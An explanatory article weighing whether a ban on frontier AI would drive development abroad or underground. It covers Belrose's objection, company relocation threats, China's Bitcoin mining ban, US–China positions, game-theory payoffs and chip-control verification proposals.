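# Would a Ban on Frontier AI Push Development Underground or Abroad?

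## What is the objection that a ban would backfire?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have asked governments to ban the development of more capable models, for a time or indefinitely, because they fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. A common objection is that a ban would stop only the people willing to obey it. Development would continue in secret, in other countries and among people who care less about safety, leaving the world in more danger than it would be without a ban.

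### What a ban would forbid

Developers train a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers inside it, over huge quantities of text and other data, until it performs well. The computing power this takes is called compute, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. The Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a yardstick when they count capacity in "H100-equivalents", performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in real training. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would keep about 2,900 of these chips busy for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 29,000 for the same period.

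Regulators like compute as a measure because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains, frontier models have gained their abilities through ever larger training runs. The paper recommends using compute only as a first filter for models that deserve closer inspection. A ban would rely on it more heavily, because a compute threshold would then separate legal work from illegal work. Less strict thresholds already exist. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) cite the EU AI Act, which puts extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a short-lived American framework that set its threshold at 10²⁶. They also forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, so regulators enforcing a fixed threshold would have more and more projects to police.

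The bans proposed in 2023 were fairly similar. According to *Pause For Thought*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's summary of that year's main debate, governments would forbid models above some limit, such as the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, then its best model. Smaller models would stay legal, perhaps under a regulator like the one for medicines. Each state would enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and would pressure countries outside the ban by refusing to sell them any.

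Whether a ban would backfire depends largely on who adopts it. A unilateral ban is adopted by a single country or bloc, while others remain free to continue developing frontier AI. An international ban here means one that includes at least the United States and China, with some way to check that both comply.

The length of a ban also matters. The best-known call for a temporary ban, or pause, was a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked for six months. *Pause For Thought* reports that many people in the debate had signed the letter, but the organisers could find nobody to defend a plain six-month stop. Most participants thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway. A "surgical" pause had more appeal. In this version, the leader stops shortly before AI becomes dangerous, for slightly less time than its lead over the next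 competitor. A leader two years ahead could stop for almost two years without falling behind, provided it knew how long its lead was and when the danger began, but it might know neither. The longest option is a total stop, which would have to hold for decades against countries that never joined.

### Belrose's argument

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, put the objection most fully in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", an essay of September 2023. An ideal pause would be a treaty among all governments with some potential to develop powerful AI. She thought such a treaty very unlikely, because every country stands to gain money and military strength by staying out, or by signing and carrying on covertly. Advocates would also have to convince all these governments within a few years that AI is as hard to control as they believe, and she noted that the Chinese public is among the most optimistic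 about AI. She did not find the treaty against chemical weapons reassuring, because advanced AI would be far more useful to an army. Her predictions therefore assume a unilateral ban, in which one or more Western countries pause and the others keep going, somewhat more slowly.

She expected illegal labs inside the pausing countries. They would not need a secret data centre at home, because they could rent machines in a country without a ban and run them over the internet. She presumed these labs would put much less effort into safety than the legal labs had. The least safety-conscious researchers would go to work for labs abroad, and with remote work they might not have to move. Governments outside the ban would court investment, hoping to get ahead of rivals that had paused.

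Law-abiding labs, meanwhile, would look for loopholes. Belrose imagined models that stay technically legal, for example by having fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than GPT-4 but using them more efficiently. A lab that finds such a loophole has no reason to hide or move abroad, so the ban would fail openly. This is the best supported of her predictions so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the first and longest stage, took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and current rules often don't count that compute.

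In December 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A ban with its limit at 10²⁶ would not have covered those models. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators use 10²⁵ instead. The company's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶, as Vladimir Nesov observed in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

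Other measures have gaps too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that labs set voluntary limits by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model compresses text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Legislators can lower a limit or combine several, but they would have to keep revising the rules, and the labs Belrose describes could look for loopholes in each new version.

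She also listed political problems with maintaining a ban. Pausing countries would be tempted to attack those that carried on, and would quarrel among themselves over when to stop. As others caught up, pressure would grow to lift the ban, perhaps all at once, with a stock of better chips ready to use (the "hardware overhang"). She thought enforcement would also get harder as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

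In a later note on the essay, Belrose wrote that even a working treaty would not win her over. She thinks a global pause is unlikely, and that if governments did achieve one, the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny to an unacceptable level. This argument is separate from her list of predictions, which is about a ban too weak to hold. Evidence that a ban is enforceable would therefore answer those predictions but not her worry about tyranny. *Pause For Thought* calls that worry silly because global treaties usually fail, either because nobody signs them or because they do not work. That is a fair reply about treaties in general, but it offers little reassurance to people who hope this one would work.

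### The 2023 debate

Belrose wrote for a debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good. All the participants regarded AI as dangerous. David Manheim wanted a regulator that would approve small models with little scrutiny and examine frontier ones. He also wanted a pause until the regulator was running, and export controls on countries that refused to cooperate. Holly Elmore argued for taking the case to the public and was already leading protests. Quintin Pope most feared that AI would concentrate power in dictators or corporations, so he opposed rules that would leave it with a few supposedly safer companies. Matthew Barnett warned that a pause might never end.

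There was little direct debate, and most of it took place in the comments under Belrose's essay. Gerald Monroe, a commenter, thought the history of nuclear weapons showed that such pauses are impossible, because many countries built the bomb. Manheim disagreed, arguing that some arms treaties had worked and that fewer countries had the bomb than would have had it without them. He also cited the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and on human cloning. He conceded to Monroe that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued, and Belrose persuaded him that nearly all the disagreement was about predictions rather than values.

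If that is right, evidence should be able to move people. Taken apart, the objection makes four predictions:

1. People and firms move to places without a ban.
2. Other states carry on, and perhaps speed up.
3. Hidden projects escape detection.
4. Enforcement weakens with time.

The first two apply most strongly to a unilateral ban. Under an international ban, a lab could relocate only to a country outside the agreement, and the largest rival would have stopped too. Hidden projects are a problem for both kinds of ban, and the passage of time is a far bigger problem for a long ban than for a short one.

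### Do people and firms move?

AI companies have twice talked publicly about leaving over regulation. Neither occasion involved a ban.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to limit the serious risks their safety tests found, build in a way to shut a model down completely, and submit to a yearly outside audit (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The letter also quoted a member of Congress, Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from Californians. Chamber of Progress made the same charge in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.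 Wiener called this a "tired argument", because the bill covered any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it was based.

Nobody found out who was right, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office expressed regret in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. A milder successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires the biggest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back it. OpenAI also changed its tone in a later letter to Newsom, asking for consistent national rules and describing California as home to many of the world's leading AI companies, which gave the state a stake in the matter.

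The European episode was shorter. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of the draft AI Act: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (quoted from Reuters in Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns*). Two days later, he said the company had no plans to leave (DW, 2023). In The Decoder's view (2023), OpenAI had never planned to, since leaving would have given Google a market of more than 500 million people. The Act passed in 2024, and OpenAI went on serving European customers.

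Some threats to leave are probably bluffs, and a company that is lobbying against a bill has every reason to exaggerate. But these cases are very little evidence of how companies would respond to a ban on training. The California bill and the EU Act both apply based on where a company's customers are. A company that moved its offices from San Francisco to Texas would still have owed California the same duties for as long as it served Californians, so it would have gained nothing by moving. OpenAI already built its models in the United States, so Altman was threatening to withdraw a product, not to move development. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, also spoke about access to the market, telling Reuters that systems which could not meet the requirements "aren't fit for the European market".

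A ban on training works differently because it applies only where the computers are located or where the developer lives and is registered. A developer could escape it by moving both abroad. It would also have a much stronger reason to move, since a training ban ends the business of building frontier models, while a safety audit only adds to its costs. A company that stayed under SB 53 might well leave under a ban. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by borrowing Wiener's approach and also banning the sale of any model trained above the limit, wherever it was trained. A company that left would then lose the customers it left behind. This would do less to deter a lab funded by a foreign government, or one that plans to sell elsewhere.

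China's June 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, in which specialised computers run around the clock to earn new coins, is a better comparison for a prohibition that did apply by location. Researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School estimated that China had 46 per cent of the world's mining power that April. After the ban, China's observable share fell to practically nothing, Fortune (2021) reported, and Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, found the United States in first place. Total mining power fell sharply at first, but by the spring of 2022 it had reached a new record, and covert mining had brought China's share back to 21 per cent, according to a later update from the school.

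China's share had already fallen from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 before the ban, so the ban did not cause all of the move. The figures for individual countries are also unreliable because miners disguise their location. The researchers suspected that apparent growth in Ireland and Germany was traffic routed through those countries. Even so, the ban reduced worldwide mining for less than a year, which is roughly what one would expect from Belrose's argument.

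It is unclear how far this applies to AI. A miner can ship machines to Kazakhstan, plug them in and sell the coins anywhere, with hardly any staff. A frontier lab depends on scarce researchers, and there is no comparable record of how many would follow it abroad, or of whether the least cautious would go first, as Belrose expects. A ban would have to apply to people as well as machines to stop researchers at home from working remotely for a foreign lab. The miners also had places to go with cheap electricity and welcoming governments. A lab that moved abroad would need a host country that had thousands of advanced chips to spare and did not want to join the ban.

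## If one country banned frontier AI, would others carry on?

A rival state with strong AI labs could carry on without attracting foreign ones. In practice, this part of the objection is about the United States and China, whose companies The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls "far and away the global leaders" in frontier AI. Most of the debate is about what China would do if the United States stopped.

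### The American case against stopping alone

On 15 September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He thought companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more willing to hold the labs responsible for what they build, but he too stressed staying ahead of China, as Qi (2026) noted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

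Johnson's reason counts against a unilateral ban, but not obviously against an international one, under which China would stop too, though he also rejected the idea of a transnational agency to regulate AI. People often confuse the two kinds of ban. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an invented dialogue, a supporter keeps proposing that both countries stop training new models, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter would rather discuss whether China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

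Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued since September 2026 for slower development, but he opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thought an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. In the last step of his plan, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and he named checking compliance as a serious difficulty. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

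A week later, on 6 December, Amodei sounded more open to one, writing that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). The pause would also have to be verifiable, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. Anthropic had set out much the same conditions in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). Amodei's company would lose a great deal under an American ban, so he is hardly a neutral judge of one. Still, he now accepts the aim of an international ban, and he disagrees with its advocates mainly about whether the United States should stop first.

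Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If that is right, a three-month American ban would probably leave the United States in front, and a three-year ban would not, unless something else held China back. The race looks even closer in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, where Qi gives the gap between the best American and Chinese models as 2.7 per cent. But that is a difference in performance, which doesn't translate directly into months.

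### What China has said

China's government has not said publicly whether it would press ahead with frontier AI if the United States banned it, or join the ban. Asked about American talk of slowing down, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that all parties should promote "open and inclusive development of AI", and that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance. The official position, as Qi reports it, favours international rules in general but commits China to nothing. By signing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, China also acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration set no limits on development.

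The commentary in Global Times is much more hostile. It describes Amodei's essay as an attempt to protect the American lead, and points out that he asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China in the same essay. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert, told the paper that American firms "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of a slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet won them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, blamed zero-sum thinking in Washington, but added that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies had to coordinate.

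These remarks come from trade and telecom specialists in a newspaper with a political line, so they are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would respond to an offer. But they do suggest how an offer might fail. A proposal to slow down that comes with export controls looks, from Beijing, like a proposal that China should stay behind. An American ban would at least be harder to dismiss that way, since Ma's complaint is that no American company will really slow down.

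American observers disagree about what China would accept. Amodei expects a partial slowdown without a treaty, in which democracies constrain China through security and export measures while China limits its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party's power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, thinks the two countries have enough common interest to start working together now. It recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of checking compliance. The two governments have made a small start. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline doesn't require either country to give up any capability, so it is little evidence that either would.

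### When racing is a mistake

Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, questioned whether a country should want to race even if its rival does. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she began with an ordinary arms race between two players. A player loses one unit by building weapons. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth ten units, so each does better by building, whether or not the other does. She then added a chance that, if either player builds, the AI destroys everyone and each player loses ten units.

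Grace worked out the case where that chance is 50 per cent. The same payoffs give the other two columns below, which show what country A can expect. Country B can expect the same with the roles reversed.

| What the two countries do | 10% risk of disaster | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A builds, B stops | 7 | −1 | −10 |
| A stops, B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
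| Both build | −2 | −6 | −10.5 |

At a 10 per cent risk, A should build regardless of B. Both countries then end up with −2, although they would have had 0 if both had stopped. At 95 per cent, A should stop regardless of B, because building only adds its own cost to an almost certain catastrophe. In the middle column, A does better by stopping if B stops and by building if B builds. With these payoffs, A should always build when the risk is below 45 per cent, copy B when it is between 45 and 90, and never build above that.

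Few people put the risk as high as 45 per cent. Grace cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, which on these numbers would be a reason to race. But she said the numbers were made up, and the result depends heavily on one of them, which counts extinction as no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction is ten times worse than losing, the point at which building alone stops being worthwhile falls from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent. A government with a fairly ordinary level of worry would then prefer that both sides stop.

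It would still have to believe the other side would stop. In the 50 per cent column, A does better by building as soon as it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that B will build. So a government can fear AI, sincerely prefer a mutual halt and race anyway because it doesn't trust its rival. This is close to Amodei's position, and it is why verification matters so much. If extinction is ten times worse than losing, the threshold rises to about 92 per cent, so a government that fears extinction enough does better by stopping even if it thinks its rival will probably build. If B is certain to build, though, A still does better by building, because the game treats the danger as fixed and A cannot reduce it by staying out.

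That last assumption is doubtful, since a country that leaves the race can work on safety instead. Grace also tried a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work benefits the other. She gave unaligned AI, meaning AI whose makers failed to get its goals right, only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and assumed that the rival was putting all its effort into speed. Even so, the best policy was to put everything into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because this took the rival halfway to a safe system. The result depends on the rival using the research. A ban would not produce that research by itself; governments would have to pay for it and keep the researchers.

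Grace thought these models were probably not very good, and claimed only that the case for going faster is far from obvious. The models support that claim. They also show that Johnson and the advocates of a ban could agree about China's intentions and still disagree about what to do, if they differ on how likely disaster is or how much worse it would be than a Chinese victory.

### Stopping first, on conditions

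A country could also pause without committing to a permanent stop. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", recommends this in a reply to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so a lasting slowdown would need China to take part.

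Lifland concedes a good deal to Belrose by not defending a unilateral ban that continues while other countries carry on developing frontier AI. They disagree over whether a temporary unilateral ban could bring about an international one.

A ban would have to actually stop frontier AI development to have much effect. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while other research continued. Lifland estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more. A short ban on large training runs alone might do the United States little harm, but it would gain little time and might not impress China.

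Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument about companies in November 2026, in response to Scott Alexander's essay "Against SURA". Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but he objects to campaigners who ask mainly or only for companies to stop on their own. He wants to keep open a fallback in which the more careful companies build a lead, use it to work on safety and release their model at the last possible moment. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is the same plan as racing, since both depend on "the good guys" getting there first.

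Irving (2026) argued in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had chosen too easy a target. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped training frontier models and moves the staff to safety work and products. If others don't follow, it starts training again. He admitted that such a promise is not simply easier to get from a company than a plain pause, because the company would have to commit to acting on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

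Stopping alone works better in some ways for a country than for a company. A company that stops can lose its place to a domestic competitor within months, whereas a US ban would stop all the domestic labs at once and risk only the country's lead over China, which is longer than any one lab's lead over its domestic rivals. A government can also bargain, for instance by offering to relax trade restrictions in return for a matching halt, which no company can do.

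Other parts of Irving's idea work less well for a country than for a company. Irving's company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, but a legislature has to write a definition that fits every lab, including those looking for loopholes. A government also cannot reassign a private lab's staff to safety work, so some of them might leave for a rival country. And the evidence would be even harder to interpret, because the government would need to know what was happening inside Chinese data centres to tell whether its invitation had worked.

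Lawmakers could make it easier to resume development by writing an expiry date into the ban, so that it lapsed unless China had joined. In 2023 Matthew Barnett feared that a pause might never end, but Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers it unlikely that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable. The drawback of an expiry date is that if China's government expected the United States to resume in six months anyway, it could use those months to catch up instead of joining.

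### Do followers depend on the leader?

China's pace may depend on America's, though the discussion so far has assumed it doesn't. Qi reports that Amodei, in his September essay, urged the United States to crack down on alleged distillation by Chinese labs, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If Chinese labs owe much of their progress to American models, an American ban would slow them too.

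It is unclear how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from distillation. The technique is standard, and even if some of these labs use it, it may not account for most of their progress. Amodei competes with them and wants tighter controls on China, so his complaint is not conclusive evidence.

Even if Chinese labs owe a great deal to American models, the effect of an American ban on training would depend on how long it lasted. Existing American models would stay in use, and Chinese labs could keep learning from them, so they would probably keep closing the gap at first. Their progress would slow once they had caught up and had to advance through their own research. A short ban might therefore end before that slowdown began, after the United States had lost most of its lead. Under a longer ban, Chinese labs would have to advance by themselves, and nobody knows how fast they would go,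 though it would depend partly on their supply of chips.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, complicate this further. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor their risks but not to restrict their publication for the time being. American companies such as Meta were then among the main publishers, so the worry was largely about what the United States might be giving away. By the summer of 2026 Americans also had capable Chinese models to download. A JPMorgan analysis that Qi quotes described new open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai as "close to the US capability frontier". Under a unilateral ban, Americans could download ever better Chinese models while their own companies were forbidden to train comparable ones. Congress could outlaw the use of these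 models, but that would be much more intrusive than a ban on large training runs.

### Cloning, gene editing and the bomb

States sometimes hold back from a useful technology while others remain free to pursue it. Grace lists human cloning and the genetic modification of people, which hardly any country pursues, although no global agreement compels countries to abstain and some might gain from going ahead. She also mentions early recombinant DNA researchers, who organised a moratorium on their own work and then replaced it with guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

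The best-known breach came from China. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world, including many in China, condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The rules did not stop He, who hid the work until the children had been born. But China did not back him, and other governments did not rush to produce edited children of their own.

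Governments pursued nuclear weapons even though some scientists showed restraint. Grace notes that Leo Szilard and other physicists arranged to withhold research that might have helped Germany. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, which continued after Germany's defeat, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Later agreements limited how many other countries acquired nuclear weapons, but the leading powers already had them.

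The main difference is what governments thought they would lose by abstaining. A country that forgoes cloning gives up a medical speciality, and any advantage from edited children would take decades to appear. But a country without the bomb could face an enemy that had it. Many American policymakers now describe AI as more like the bomb. The Cairo Review summarises their view as the belief that the first country to reach something like AGI, meaning AI as capable as people across the board, will win because it will use the advantage for strategic ends. As long as leaders in Washington and Beijing believe this, the nuclear precedent is the better guide, and an American ban would probably not lead China to stop developing frontier AI.

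Governments can change their minds about what is in their interest. Grace points out that people everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If leaders came to see uncontrollable AI as a threat to their own power, they might limit it at home whatever their rivals did. Amodei applies the same reasoning when he forecasts that China will restrain its own AI to protect the Communist Party. Neither Guo's statement nor the commentary in Global Times shows any sign of such a change yet.

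## Could chip controls prevent or expose hidden projects?

Advocates of a ban reply that frontier AI is hard to hide because it needs thousands of scarce chips. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international pause, argues that governments could control frontier AI by controlling these chips, and many researchers who study compute regulation agree. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by United Nations advisers, lists compute among the most promising things for inspectors to check.

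### The supply chain

Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, etches the designs onto silicon using extreme ultraviolet light machines made only by ASML, a Dutch company. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a single package. No other company can yet do this at a comparable scale, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

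Each of these stages is a chokepoint, because so few firms carry it out that a government could control supply by controlling them. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to a data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production, since only a handful of plants make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex.

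China is a partial exception, because it has its own chip industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that, even on very generous assumptions, Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. But those assumptions include two million Huawei chips in 2026, so even a small share can mean many chips. Inspectors could count them only if China agreed.

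Controls on production also do nothing about the millions of chips that companies already own.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, published one of the most detailed plans in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

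Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, owners would have to keep any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these groups, then update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would monitor how the chips were used, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not determine. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold because a group of that size, even working very efficiently, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

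Members of the agreement could not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside it. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres. Members would promise not to retaliate against such an attack, but a country outside the agreement would not have made that promise.

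Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in Time magazine in March 2023 that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states in its preamble that the treaty's stability depends on the ability to check that everyone complies. The threat of an airstrike might deter a small country but is much less credible against a nuclear power, so the plan depends on China and the United States both joining willingly.

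The agreement would also let the United States and China each block inspections on their own soil. A member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours, but only if both countries approved the request. A veto would look suspicious, and the other side could still act on its own intelligence. The agreement would therefore rely heavily on spies and informants.

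### Plan A

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project published a different scheme in July 2026, in a scenario called "AI 2040: Plan A". In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters recommend this scenario but don't predict that it will happen.

Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, lists its chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. Data centres that train AI would publish the size of their training runs and prove they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, software on the chips would let either the United States or China stop them at any time.

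MIRI wants to hold training at a low level, but Plan A lets the world's computing power keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts the growth at about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. To discourage cheating, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada.

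Forethought, a research group, doubts that this threat would work. With so much computing power available, a country that cheated might finish within days, before anyone noticed and responded. The other country would also know that if it destroyed the cheat's data centres, it would lose its own. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that radar can show clearly whether someone has launched a missile, while experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

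The scenario's team is less worried about secret projects than about politics. In comments published with *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one member wrote that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal. The team gave such a project about a 10 per cent chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040, and the deal about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then. The team supports the plan, and its estimates depend on monitoring that nobody has yet tried.

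Some of that monitoring technology does not exist. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that many systems are missing by the plan's own assessment, and that the plan needs owners to declare about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. The remaining one per cent of today's stock would be about 200,000 chips. Harack (2025) is more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and describes workable methods that research in the next few years could make cheaper and more secure.

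Chip controls also bear on Belrose's fear that enforcing a global ban would lead to tyranny. Alexander compares Plan A's rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without turning the country into a police state. The comparison seems fair for a register of chip factories. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expresses more concern about the data centres, because governments would have physical access to the machines that handle everyone's conversations with AI. MIRI's plan would also restrict research and send officials to interview scientists, and these measures are harder to compare with regulating a pharmacy.

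### How small a data centre can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three problems: stopping people from misusing the chips they control, keeping track of new chips, and finding undeclared ones. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. Inspectors can always cut the power to chips they have located, and governments can halt production if they lose track of new ones, but inspectors can't shut down a data centre they haven't found.

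Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is large and unusual. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten, who set the 10-megawatt threshold, stress that it rests on that single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government deliberately hid it.

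Whether a hidden site of this size matters depends on the legal limit. If each H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten thousand of them would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but about three days to reach 10²⁴. The other times below use the same assumptions.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
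| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

With a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, satellites would have a good chance of finding any site that could exceed it within nine months. With MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, a hundred chips could exceed it in the same time, and satellites would not help find them. A strict limit leaves a wider safety margin, but inspectors have to look for much smaller sites. Scher and colleagues accept that groups of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and would rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

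But breaking MIRI's limit is much easier than catching up with the frontier. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is small by current standards, and a lab also needs computing power for the experiments that come before a big run. With present methods, a hundred hidden chips would breach the treaty but pose little danger. Ten thousand would be more worrying, since they could complete a run a hundred times as large, 10²⁶ FLOP, in 290 days.

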